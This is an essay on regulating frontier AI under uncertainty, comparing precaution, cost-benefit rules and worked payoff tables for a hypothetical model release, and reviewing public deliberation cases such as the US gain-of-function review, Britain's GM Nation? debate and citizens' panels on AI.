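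Developers therefore pay for most of the analysis and choose most of the tests, but neither law requires them to persuade an authority before release. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it must justify the order. REACH is stricter in one respect because it prescribes standard tests for chemicals, while no comparable list exists for AI.

A safety case would require more of developers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer starts with a claim, such as that a model available only through its servers will not give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, then divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It might cite a laboratory trial as evidence that the model lacks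 the ability, or the results of attempts to defeat its filters as evidence that they would block dangerous requests. Critics can then challenge a particular step, which is difficult with a long report that lists test scores and concludes that the model is safe.

Safety-critical industries have used this method for decades, with mixed results. After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit safety cases to a regulator, which must accept them before a platform may operate. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Anyone who has to argue for a conclusion is tempted to stop looking for reasons against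 it, so a safety case needs a reader with the time to examine it and the authority to reject it.

OpenAI addressed safety cases in a post on 28 September 2026. A developer that writes a safety case accepts the duty to produce an argument, but it has not accepted the full burden of proof if it also decides what "acceptably safe" means and whether the argument succeeds.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could test the argument against evidence that the public cannot see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. But when METR worked inside Anthropic, the company's redactions kept others from checking the result. Evaluators also can only recommend a delay, not impose one.

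Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of frontier developers. The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 also calls for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, but the Associated Press and other outlets reported that it is voluntary. The value of an audit depends on what the auditor assesses. If auditors check whether a company followed its own safety policy, they can give a clean report to a company with a weak policy. Judging whether the model is safe requires a standard, and there is no agreed standard yet. It also matters who pays the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could switch to other agencies, and many of the ratings proved far too generous.

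Some developers now say that voluntary arrangements are not enough. Chris Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, committed OpenAI to working with Congress on mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and to supporting state laws in the meantime. Who bears the burden of proof would depend on how such rules were written. If Congress required tests whenever a model reached a capability threshold, developers would have to supply data, as chemical companies do. If it required a regulator's approval above that threshold, developers would have to persuade the regulator, which could refuse.

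## Comparing the options, including doing nothing

Refusing to release a technology also has consequences, some of which may be deadly, whoever bears the burden of proof. This is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's main argument against the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he says "forbids all courses of action, including inaction" (*Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, 2003). He defines the strong version as a rule that requires regulation whenever a risk to health, safety or the environment is scientifically plausible, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He accepts weak versions, such as Rio's, as sensible and close to a truism.

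### Sunstein's objection and Stirling's reply

Restrictions do harm partly by taking away benefits. Longer trials of new medicines, for example, protect some patients from bad drugs but delay good drugs for others. Restrictions can also push people towards harmful substitutes, as when a country that bans nuclear power burns more coal.

One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, which would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between five and 112 lives. But in 2001 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies to close, leaving people to dig wells with even worse water. The spending might also cause deaths, because it leaves people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates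 of one death for every $7.25 million or $15 million of regulatory cost. At those rates, the arsenic rule would cause between 13 and 28 deaths a year. Economists dispute such figures and Sunstein doesn't vouch for them, but the strong principle requires only a plausible risk.

Sunstein thinks people find guidance in the precautionary principle only because they overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, trust nature more than technology, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect probabilities and the side effects of regulation. But he grants that people tend to be unrealistically optimistic and that officials may ignore harms beyond the short run. These biases can favour inaction, so a crude precautionary rule sometimes does good in practice.

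Stirling replies that he requires precaution to cover every option alike, including doing nothing. He agrees with the critics that applying it selectively can damage health or the environment, but he blames the officials who do so, not the principle. He adds that holding back one technology usually helps another, so precaution would steer innovation without stopping it. For example, limits on genetically modified crops favoured conventional breeding guided by genetic markers.

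This reply answers the charge of paralysis, but if precaution applies equally to a nuclear reactor, a coal plant and a power cut, it can't be used to choose between them, so someone still has to compare the harms. The reply also undercuts the one-sided burden of proof in the Wingspread statement. If every option needed proof of safety, including carrying on as before, none would pass. Sunstein anticipated this. He accepted that people could amend the principle to avoid paralysis, but thought the result would increasingly resemble a weighing of costs and benefits. *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein, 2005) recommends such weighing as the more principled approach.

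Symmetrical precaution still differs from a standard cost-benefit study, mainly in what analysts do when they lack a sound probability. They keep the disputed range, favour reversible options and look for alternatives that the proponent never offered. The OECD's *The PP as a regulatory approach* (PP stands for precautionary principle) takes a similar approach to energy. When a technology could credibly help against climate change, the OECD wants regulators to work out which choice is actually precautionary. If the technology's potential harm justifies caution, the OECD favours restrictions, strict monitoring and gradual introduction.

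The OECD also describes a narrower principle from the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his colleagues, which applies only when ruin is possible and forbids any action that could cause it. This gives clear guidance if only one option could be ruinous, but if releasing a technology and withholding it could both end in ruin, the principle forbids both and leads to the same paralysis Sunstein describes.

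### Japan's nuclear shutdown

Japan's response to the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant is a rare case in which economists have measured the deaths caused by a precaution. Reactors across the country stopped for inspection and did not restart, and by May 2012 none was running. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised their prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, investigated whether people died because they could no longer afford to keep warm.

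Japan's regional utilities had relied on nuclear power to very different degrees, so electricity prices rose much more in some regions than in others. The economists used these differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use when prices rose, and whether deaths in very cold weather rose with prices. Comparing regions helps because a harsh winter or an ageing population affects the whole country, and someone who only compared the years before and after the accident could mistake either for an effect of price.

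Neidell and colleagues estimated about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28 per cent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national total was about 4,600. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they compared this with the toll of the accident. They put deaths from the evacuation at 1,232 and projected deaths from radiation at 130, and knew of no death so far directly attributable to radiation. The 2019 paper concludes that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident. The abstract of *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) omits this conclusion.

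The comparison doesn't show that the shutdown was a mistake. Closing other reactors could not undo the accident, but it lowered the chance of another while engineers checked some fifty reactors against stronger earthquakes and higher tsunamis. On the national estimate, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years to save as many lives as it took. It therefore looks to have done more harm than good, unless a much worse accident was possible. In March 2011 government advisers drew up a worst case in which people might have had to leave Tokyo.

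The winter deaths were also not an inevitable result of closing reactors. The government could have kept them shut and paid for low-income elderly people's heating, so the study measures the combined effect of a shutdown and a pricing policy. But an estimate based on prices omits deaths from the extra air pollution. Most deaths from the accident itself also resulted from a precaution, the evacuation. Sunstein had similarly questioned the Soviet Union's relocation of 400,000 people after the Chernobyl disaster.

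Whatever one thinks of the shutdown, the estimate of winter deaths is useful because it measures the kind of invisible harm that defenders of permission by default complain about. Doctors see deaths from cold every winter, so only a statistical comparison could reveal the extra deaths.

### One choice under four rules

The choice between options depends on the decision rule, as an invented case shows. A government is deciding how to handle a new AI model that may be benign or hazardous. It can allow full release, require a staged release to a limited group under monitoring, or have the developer hold the model back. The payoffs are in arbitrary units of net public benefit.

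| Option | If benign | If hazardous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −1,000 | 950 |
| Staged release | 80 | −80 | 30 |
| Hold | 50 | −50 | 50 |

Holding a benign model still has a value of 50, because the public has older models and the developer can use the new one in research. Holding a hazardous model has a value of −50, because somebody might steal it or misuse it inside the company. Neither value is zero, so "doing nothing" is not a neutral baseline. The phrase is also ambiguous, because a developer that does nothing holds the model, but if a government without a licensing law does nothing, the result is full release.

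Under the first rule, expected value, the government multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results. If *p* is the probability that the model is hazardous, the expected payoffs are 100 − 1,100*p* for full release, 80 − 160*p* for staging and 50 − 100*p* for holding. Full release is best when *p* is below about 2.1 per cent, staging is best between that and 50 per cent, and holding is best above 50 per cent. Two advisers who put *p* at 3 per cent and 40 per cent could therefore agree on staging.

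Maximin selects holding because holding's worst outcome is −50, compared with −80 and −1,000 for the other options. It would select holding even if the chance of a hazard were one in a billion, which is why Gardiner sets conditions for using it.

A third rule, minimax regret, selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances. Staging yields 20 fewer units than full release if the model is benign and 30 fewer than holding if it is hazardous, so its maximum regret is 30. The maximum is 950 for full release and 50 for holding, so staging is the choice under this rule.

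This seems a sensible compromise, but adding an option that nobody would choose can change the answer. Suppose an official proposes deleting the model and spending heavily on defences, which would be worth −100 if the model were benign and 10 if it were hazardous. The best payoff in the hazardous case is now 10, so the largest regret rises to 90 for staging and to 60 for holding. Deletion has a largest regret of 200, so the government would not pick it, yet adding it moves the choice from staging to holding, which means that whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result.

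The fourth rule, satisficing, favours the option that gives an acceptable result over the widest range of assumptions. If the government wants an expected payoff of at least 40, full release achieves it only when *p* is below 5.5 per cent, holding when *p* is up to 10 per cent, and staging when *p* is up to 25 per cent. The drawback of this rule is that someone has to choose the minimum acceptable payoff.

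So far we have assumed that staging contains most of the harm. The next table compares the results if the loss from staging a hazardous model is 600 instead of 80.

| Rule | Staging contains harm well (−80) | Staging contains harm poorly (−600) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Full release below 2.1%, staging up to 50%, hold above | Full release below 4.8%, staging up to 5.2%, hold above |
| Maximin | Hold | Hold |
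| Minimax regret | Staging | Hold |
| Satisficing (at least 40) | Staging | Hold |

If containment is poor, staging is almost never the best option. Under minimax regret, holding becomes the better choice once the loss from staging exceeds 100, which is only slightly worse than the original figure. The assumption about containment therefore matters more than the exact probability, because if staging works, expected value gives the same decision at any probability between about 2 and 50 per cent.

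This helps a government whose advisers cannot agree on *p*, because it can investigate containment more directly than *p*. It can pay testers to try to get past the filters, check how quickly the developer can cut off a user, and find out whether the first users could pass the model's abilities on to others.

Competitors can also change which option is best. Suppose a foreign rival will soon release an equally hazardous model without safeguards, which adds a loss of 850 to both staging and holding in the hazardous case. Full release then has the highest expected payoff until *p* reaches 22 per cent, up from about 2 per cent, because restraint prevents much less harm. This arithmetic underlies the claim that one country's caution is pointless, but it depends on the rival's model being as dangerous and arriving almost as soon. If staging gives hospitals and banks six months to repair their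 software before the rival's release, the extra loss may be far below 850.

### Looking for the conditions that break a plan

Robust decision making extends the idea behind satisficing to problems with many uncertainties. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed it for cases in which experts cannot agree on a model or on probabilities. Analysts start with a plan and search for futures in which it fails, rather than predicting the future and then looking for the best plan, as they traditionally do.

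Analysts list the uncertainties outside their control, the measures they could take and the results people care about, and build a model that connects them. A computer runs each plan through thousands of combinations of assumptions. The analysts then look for the conditions that the failures have in common, revise the plan to cope with them and run it again. RAND researchers used the method with the US Bureau of Reclamation to test water plans for the Colorado River. They could vary the river's flow and the demand for water without first agreeing on how fast the climate would change.

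The invented case can be worked out by hand. The table varies the probability of a hazard and the loss if a staged model turns out to be hazardous, and leaves the other payoffs unchanged.

| Probability of a hazard | Staging has the best expected payoff if its loss is below | Best option if the loss is greater |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 353 | Full release |
| 5% | 620 | Full release or hold, which tie |
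| 10% | 320 | Hold |
| 20% | 170 | Hold |
| 40% | 95 | Hold |

A government confident that the loss would stay below 95 can stage the release without knowing whether the probability is 3 or 40 per cent. If it thinks the loss might be 300, it needs to know whether the probability is above about 11 per cent. Robust decision making is most useful for finding such break points, because they show which research could change the decision.

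The method has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, hydrologists have a tested model of how water moves through the Colorado basin, but nobody has a comparable model of how a new AI system will affect crime, research and employment. Running a model with a million different sets of numbers won't reveal a mechanism that the model leaves out. Second, the analysts choose which futures to test. If they include a terrible enough future for every plan, every plan fails, and Sunstein's objection applies again.

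### Mapping disagreement over values

The payoff table also assumes that people agree on what counts as a benefit. When they don't, an analyst can use multi-criteria mapping, Stirling's version of the multi-criteria methods he recommends for ambiguity. He and Sue Mayer applied it to genetically modified crops in *A novel approach to the appraisal of technological risk* (2001).

They interviewed 12 people from different sides of the British debate, including scientists, officials, company staff and campaigners. Each participant compared six ways of growing oilseed rape. Three applied different controls to a crop modified to survive a weedkiller. The others were organic farming, conventional intensive farming and integrated pest management, in which farmers combine several methods to reduce pesticide use. Participants could add options and chose their own criteria.

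For every criterion, a participant gave each option one score on optimistic assumptions and another on pessimistic ones, and explained the difference. They then gave each criterion a weight. An option's overall performance is

*V* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …,

where each *s* is a score and each *w* is the weight of that criterion. Using the optimistic and pessimistic scores in turn produces a range for each option, so uncertainty stays visible in the result.

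The 12 participants ranked the options differently, and Stirling and Mayer did not average their answers into a single ranking. Organic farming did well with people of quite different outlooks, whereas ratings of the modified crop depended much more on who was judging. Because the study compared ways of farming, participants could weigh the modified crop against an alternative that a safety assessment of the crop alone would have ignored.

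Twelve hand-picked people cannot show what the public thinks, and someone with a stake in the outcome can give a rival option the lowest possible score. Written reasons for the scores make this easier to spot but don't prevent it. The study is stronger evidence that the result depends on the framing than it is for organic farming. Stirling reports that assessments of energy and chemicals are also sensitive to assumptions, and that equally authoritative studies have very different results.

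The method would suit decisions about an AI model that finds flaws in software. Suppose a participant scores two options from 0 to 100 on how much faulty software gets repaired and on how well the option prevents misuse.

| Option | Repair (pessimistic–optimistic) | Preventing misuse | Overall, equal weights | Overall, 80% weight on repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 70–90 | 10–50 | 40–70 | 58–82 |
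| Access for vetted security teams | 50–70 | 60–90 | 55–80 | 52–74 |

The participant leans towards vetted access when the weights are equal, but towards general release when most of the weight is on repair. The ranges overlap in both cases, so the ranking is uncertain even for someone who has settled on the weights. Better evidence on preventing misuse would help, since the range there is wide. Further tests of the model can't settle the choice of weights, because that is a question of values.

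### Radical optionality

Many governments would rather not choose between restriction and release yet. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends that they avoid heavy regulation for now while building the expertise, information and legal powers to regulate well later.

They start from four assumptions. Transformative AI, which they define as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, might arrive within ten years. Its abilities, benefits and risks are profoundly uncertain, as is the best response. A technology this powerful, with civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight. Governments take years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists to start.

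The measures they favour mostly produce information. Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive findings to a government office. Independent auditors would later check the policies and whether companies follow them. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law. Governments would fund testing centres, hire specialists, share findings with allies and help developers protect model weights from theft.

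Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update quickly. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for one of the world's leading systems. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature. For similar reasons, Winter and Bullock oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws before Congress has decided what should replace them.

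One argument against laissez-faire is that even its advocates would not let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and transformative AI may have comparable military importance. Another is that a government that has made no preparations may panic after a disaster and regulate badly, which would hurt the industry as well.

They argue that the strictest form of precaution would prohibit transformative AI for the foreseeable future, since every revolutionary technology carries risks, and that precaution ignores the harm regulation can do. They consider the argument from catastrophe sound in theory but inconclusive for AI, because research would probably continue in authoritarian states and powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. This raises the problem with Taleb's rule again, since either allowing or prohibiting AI could lead to ruin. Given this uncertainty, they presume that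 new technologies are usually beneficial in the long run. They also doubt officials' ability to regulate in advance, citing the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made largely obsolete.

The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments should spend almost unlimited money on preparation, on the grounds that even a 5 per cent chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost. This is the weakest part of the essay. The same reasoning could justify an expensive restriction with a 5 per cent chance of helping, unless restrictions are more likely to do harm. Winter and Bullock rely on their general presumption about technology to argue that they are. Sunstein's arsenic example also applies to their proposal, since taxes leave people poorer whether the money pays for clean water or for AI specialists.

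This approach differs from Stirling's version of precaution much less than the essay's criticism of precaution suggests. Stirling also favours reversibility, flexibility and better information, and he doesn't require bans. Winter and Bullock say that a version of precaution incorporating cost-benefit analysis "might not be inconsistent" with their approach. They add that the EU endorses this version and that it underlies the EU's AI code of practice.

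The main difference is that Stirling's starting presumption favors health and the environment, while Winter and Bullock's favors innovation. Stirling also wants the public to influence which technologies companies develop, whereas Winter and Bullock would leave that mostly to developers and rely on elected politicians to supervise the regulators.

The essay also does not address the fact that keeping the government's options open does not always keep society's options open. A well-staffed agency can do little about a dangerous model after its developer has published the weights, so a strategy of preserving options should sometimes favour an early restriction. The OECD describes a related idea from economics, the real-options approach, under which it can be worth paying more for safety than the estimated benefit if the possible loss is uncertain and irreversible. In the invented case with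 good containment and a 10 per cent chance of a hazard, staging has an expected payoff of 64. If the government could first learn with certainty whether the model was hazardous, the expected payoff would rise to 85. Waiting for such a test would be worthwhile if the delay reduced the payoff by less than 21. No real test is that good, but the calculation shows the value of learning about a hazard while someone can still act on it.

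Winter and Bullock do not say what evidence should lead a government to start restricting AI. In a shorter restatement of the argument in July, Bullock (2026) accepts that people may disagree about when that moment has come, and that supporters of restrictive rules will think the strategy doesn't go far enough. He still expects those supporters to prefer it to the status quo, and they probably should, since most of its measures would also help a government that later decided on a ban. But a government that prepares will still have to choose between the options later.

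### What each option for AI gives up

The real choice for AI includes more than release or prohibition. Several of the options below can also be combined.

| Option | Benefits it forgoes |
|---|---|
| No new rules | Early warning, and the chance to stop a release that nobody can later recall |
| Mandatory reporting, testing and audits | Some speed and secrecy for developers; proportionally more for small ones |
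| Filters on a model that the developer hosts | Legitimate work that resembles misuse, such as some vaccine research and security testing |
| Staged access | Help for people outside the first group, and the discovery of faults that only wide use reveals |
| Keeping the weights private | Private use on people's own computers, independent research and some competition |
| Narrower systems built for one task | Unexpected uses and the convenience of a single general model |
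| Holding a model until tests or safeguards improve | Medical, scientific and defensive uses during the delay, and possibly a lead over less careful rivals |
| Prohibiting an ability or a class of models | All of its benefits, including defence against anyone who breaks the ban |

A fair assessment of whether to hold a new model for six months compares the extra benefits and the extra harm it would bring in that time. Supporters and opponents of restriction both tend to exaggerate what is at stake in a single decision. People, including criminals, can keep using the models already on sale, so holding one model neither deprives the world of AI nor removes every danger that AI presents.

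Suppose researchers expect a new model to help them find a treatment that will save 2,000 lives a year. If withholding the model for six months delays the treatment by six months, 1,000 people will die whom the treatment would have saved. If the researchers can do most of the work with existing models and lose only one month, the number is about 170. A developer who cites the treatment as a reason for immediate release should have to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

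## Running the deliberation

A developer who cites a life-saving treatment as a reason for immediate release should have to defend that claim to people who can question it. Public meetings and expert panels often fail at this because nobody has settled what the participants are deciding or what will happen to their conclusions. A rigorous deliberation has a question written down in advance, balanced evidence, experts who argue against each other in front of the participants, a record of dissent, and a defined role in the final decision. Someone who wasn't there should be able to learn from the record why people disagreed and what officials had to do next.

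### Analysis and deliberation together

The best-known model comes from *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by the US National Research Council. At the time, agencies usually involved the public last, after scientists had calculated a risk and officials were ready to explain it. The council proposed an "analytic-deliberative process", in which analysis and deliberation alternate from the start. Analysts answer factual questions with methods their profession accepts. Officials, experts and affected people deliberate to decide which questions the analysts should answer and, later, what the answers mean for the decision.

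Suppose a city plans an incinerator and toxicologists estimate how many cancers its smoke would cause. Residents then ask about asthma and lorry traffic, which nobody has studied. The analysts study these too, and their new figures change what the residents argue about. The council would judge such a process partly by whether the analysts got the science right (the cancer estimate is sound) and got the right science (they also studied asthma). It would also ask whether the right people took part and whether they could affect the result. The summary that reaches the decision-maker should be accurate, balanced and informative. The council wanted much less than this for routine decisions.

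In a 2008 essay, Stirling distinguished appraisals that close down a debate from those that open it up. The first kind ends in one recommendation, such as approval with conditions. The second sets out several defensible courses of action, with the assumptions and values that favour each. The choice of technique does not by itself determine which kind results. A citizens' jury closes down debate if it must reach a unanimous verdict. Multi-criteria mapping relies on numbers and specialists but opens up debate by keeping disagreement visible.

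*The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal* (Stirling, 2003) illustrates how closing down can hide uncertainty. Across 63 large studies of eight ways to generate electricity, the estimated health and environmental costs of a single technology vary by several orders of magnitude. The ranges overlap so much that even the ranking of the technologies is unclear. Individual studies give very precise figures, so a minister who reads only one would not see this uncertainty.

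However, a minister who receives four defensible options can pick the one she wanted all along and cite the appraisal in support. Opening up the appraisal does not prevent this, but it makes the choice visibly hers and lets opponents see which assumption to attack. It makes sense for the appraisers to open up the options and for the accountable official to choose among them, giving written reasons.

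### Designing the process

Whoever writes the question influences the answer. "Should the developer release this model?" permits only a yes or a no, whereas "Who, if anyone, should have access to a model that finds flaws in software, and on what conditions?" also allows for vetted access. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) lists nine criteria for a good process. One is that the public should take part as soon as value judgements matter, which usually means before anyone has fixed the question.

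Organisers then have to choose participants. Representatives of interest groups know the subject but have positions to defend. To find ordinary citizens, organisers usually draw names by lot and adjust the selection for age, sex, region and education. Small panels can easily leave out minorities. If one person in 20 has a disability that affects how they use AI, a random panel of 12 has a 54 per cent chance of including nobody with one, compared with about 5 per cent for a panel of 60. Panels whose members start out in agreement can also become more extreme and more uniform in their views. This happened to most groups in a 2005 study, in which Sunstein and two colleagues had residents of left-leaning Boulder and right-leaning Colorado Springs discuss climate change and two other political questions in separate groups for each city.

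Participants need evidence that both sides accept as fair, though not necessarily as complete. Organisers can give the briefing papers to opposing experts before the event and print any unresolved objections. Participants should also be able to call their own witnesses.

Organisers can collect participants' views through a show of hands, a joint statement or private answers. Joint statements reward compromise and can hide minority views. Private questionnaires before and after the discussion show who changed their mind, and a comparison group that fills in the same questionnaires without taking part shows whether the discussion was the cause. Participants should score each option and give reasons, because officials can't learn from a vote alone what would change it.

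The published record should include the question, the evidence, the spread of views and the minority's reasons in its own words. Someone must have a duty to reply, because otherwise officials can ignore the recommendations. Before Ireland's citizens' assembly first met in 2016, parliament resolved that the government would respond to each of the assembly's recommendations. The assembly's proposals on abortion led to a referendum in May 2018.

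### The gain-of-function review

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, usually to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists argued for three years about whether the knowledge was worth the danger. In the summer of 2014, American federal laboratories had several accidents, including possible exposures to live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox.

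On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, later exempted ten of them.

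The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, led the review that followed. NIH commissioned a risk-benefit analysis from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, and a separate ethical analysis from the philosopher Michael Selgelid. The National Academies held two public meetings where supporters and opponents of the research debated, one before the analysis began and one after a draft was available. This sequence closely resembled the council's alternation of analysis and deliberation.

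Gryphon's report ran to more than 1,000 pages. Its analysts mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones and did not try to calculate the absolute chance of a pandemic, partly because good records of laboratory accidents and human error were scarce. They assessed the benefits qualitatively. The board therefore could not subtract risks from benefits on a common scale and had to use judgement. In May 2016 it concluded that most gain-of-function research needed no extra oversight, but that a small subset did, namely experiments likely to produce a virus that was both highly virulent and able to spread uncontrollably among people. The board also accepted that some studies should not go ahead.

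The White House issued guidance in January 2017. That December the health department adopted a framework under which a committee would review such proposals before funding, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. The review therefore led directly to a policy, which most deliberations don't. The pause helped because it gave the scientists who wanted their grants back as much reason to finish the review as their critics had to take part in it.

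The arrangements had two serious weaknesses. NIH both funded the research and organised much of the inquiry into it. Although a pandemic would affect everybody, members of the public could do little more than comment at meetings that scientists and officials dominated.

The new committee then worked in private. In 2019 the journal *Science* revealed that the committee had approved bird flu experiments by Kawaoka and Fouchier without announcing its decision or reasons. Funding agencies referred very few proposals to it. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the department for not explaining when an experiment could be "reasonably anticipated" to create a dangerous pathogen.

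A broader policy, published in May 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to halt funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. The review had settled the definitions for a few years, but people did not trust it enough for its results to last through a pandemic and two changes of government.

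### GM Nation?

Britain tried a much more open process in 2003. Campaigners had been attacking trial fields of genetically modified (GM) crops, and the government had to decide whether farmers could grow them commercially. An advisory commission recommended a public debate, arguing that policy should "expose, respect and embrace the differences of view which exist". According to *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, the government pledged to consider the public's views alongside expert advice. It also ordered a scientific review and a cost-benefit study.

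An independent board, with members from all sides of the argument, oversaw the debate. Rowe and colleagues, its official evaluators, report that it began in November 2002 with nine workshops of 16 to 20 people. Eight were made up of people with no involvement in the issue, whose concerns were meant to shape the questions. The main debate ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. About 1,000 people attended six national meetings. Councils and other large organisations hosted about 40 more, and local groups held over 600. In all, some 20,000 people took part in meetings, and the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires.

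The board knew anyone could attend an open meeting, so it also recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population. They met in ten groups, spent two weeks reading about GM and keeping diaries, and then met again. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports a separate national survey that the evaluators commissioned, and the results differed sharply.

| Group | Size | Recruitment | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who returned questionnaires | 36,553 | Chose themselves | 86% did not want to eat GM food and 2% were happy to; just over half wanted no GM crops ever |
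| Discussion groups | 77 | Recruited as a cross-section | Wanted delay rather than abandonment; more doubt |
| Survey respondents | 1,363 | Representative quota sample | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, 39% did neither |

The figures Just Food published for eating GM food and the survey's figures for opposing it come from different questions. But *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared the open responses with survey answers to equivalent questions, and also found that the open responses did not represent the public, many of whom were ambivalent. More responses would not have solved the problem. If 36 per cent of a population are opponents and each is 11 times as likely as anyone else to return a form, opponents will account for 86 per cent of the forms returned. Fewer than one Briton in 1,000 returned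 a form, so an imbalance of that size could easily arise.

The 77 recruits are the more interesting group because their views changed. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that over the two weeks they became more convinced of some benefits, notably in medicine, but also more worried about the risks and very uncertain about long-term effects on health. This contradicts the belief that people oppose a technology only because they don't understand it. However, discussion itself may have made the groups more worried, as Sunstein's experiment would suggest, and there was no comparison group to rule this out. National opinion did not harden in the same way. The polling company MORI measured opposition at 46 per cent in June and 36 per cent just after the debate, though in separate surveys.

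On 9 March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that Britain would oppose the commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested, and would accept one GM maize under conditions (Hansard, 2004). She based the decision on farm-scale trials, which had found that the beet and rape were worse for wildlife than conventional varieties and that the maize was better. When a Conservative MP asked what the point of the debate had been, she replied that the people who proposed it had never intended "some kind of referendum".

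Beckett was right that self-selected questionnaires should not bind a government, but nobody had defined what else the debate was for. The previous year, a minister had told Parliament that the government would judge the debate by the opportunities it gave people to understand the issues and reach their own view (Hansard, 2003). The debate could meet that standard without affecting policy. The board listed an impact on government among its indicators of success, but the evaluators received its final objectives only after the first workshop. The evaluators concluded that the debate's influence was minor.

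The timing made this almost inevitable. UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004) dates the first results of the farm trials to October 2003, three months after the last meeting, so the public debated the crops without the evidence that decided the matter. In *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), a committee of MPs called the debate "an opportunity missed" and blamed the government for giving it too little money and an "absurdly tight deadline".

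In the end, nobody grew the maize. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reports that the manufacturer withdrew three weeks after the announcement because the government's conditions made the crop uneconomic. The cost-benefit study had already predicted that hostile consumers and retailers would limit any profit. Public opinion may therefore have affected the outcome more through the market than through the 600 meetings.

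### Citizens deliberate about AI

Governments and developers have since consulted the public about AI, though usually on narrower questions.

| Organiser | Participants | Task | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's digital ministry, March 2024 | About 450, recruited by random text message | A day of small online discussions about AI and fraudulent advertising | A law in July 2024 requiring platforms to verify advertisers |
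| Belgian government, early 2024 | 60, drawn by lot | Three weekends on AI in the EU | Recommendations to EU leaders, who had no duty to reply |
| Meta and Stanford, results in April 2024 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Online discussion of how chatbots should behave | Advice to Meta, not binding |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, paper in 2024 | About 1,000 Americans | Proposing and voting on principles for a model | A trained research model, and one new principle for Claude |
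| OpenAI, August 2025 | Over 1,000 in several countries | Ranking a model's answers and explaining the choice | Some changes to OpenAI's published rules for its models |

Taiwan's exercise has the clearest link to a decision. The ministry used the assembly to find out what people would accept, and a law along similar lines passed within four months. However, fraudulent advertisements using celebrities' faces were already a political problem, so the government might well have acted anyway. The timing was less helpful in Belgium, where the panel first met after EU negotiators had reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023.

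Stanford's researchers polled the Meta participants before and after they talked, to measure how their opinions changed. By the end, majorities in all four countries thought AI had had a positive effect. Majorities also accepted chatbots behaving like humans or drawing on a user's earlier conversations, as long as users knew about it. These are useful answers to Meta's questions. But Meta was also publishing the weights of its leading models at the time, and the participants were not considering that decision, which had much larger and less reversible consequences.

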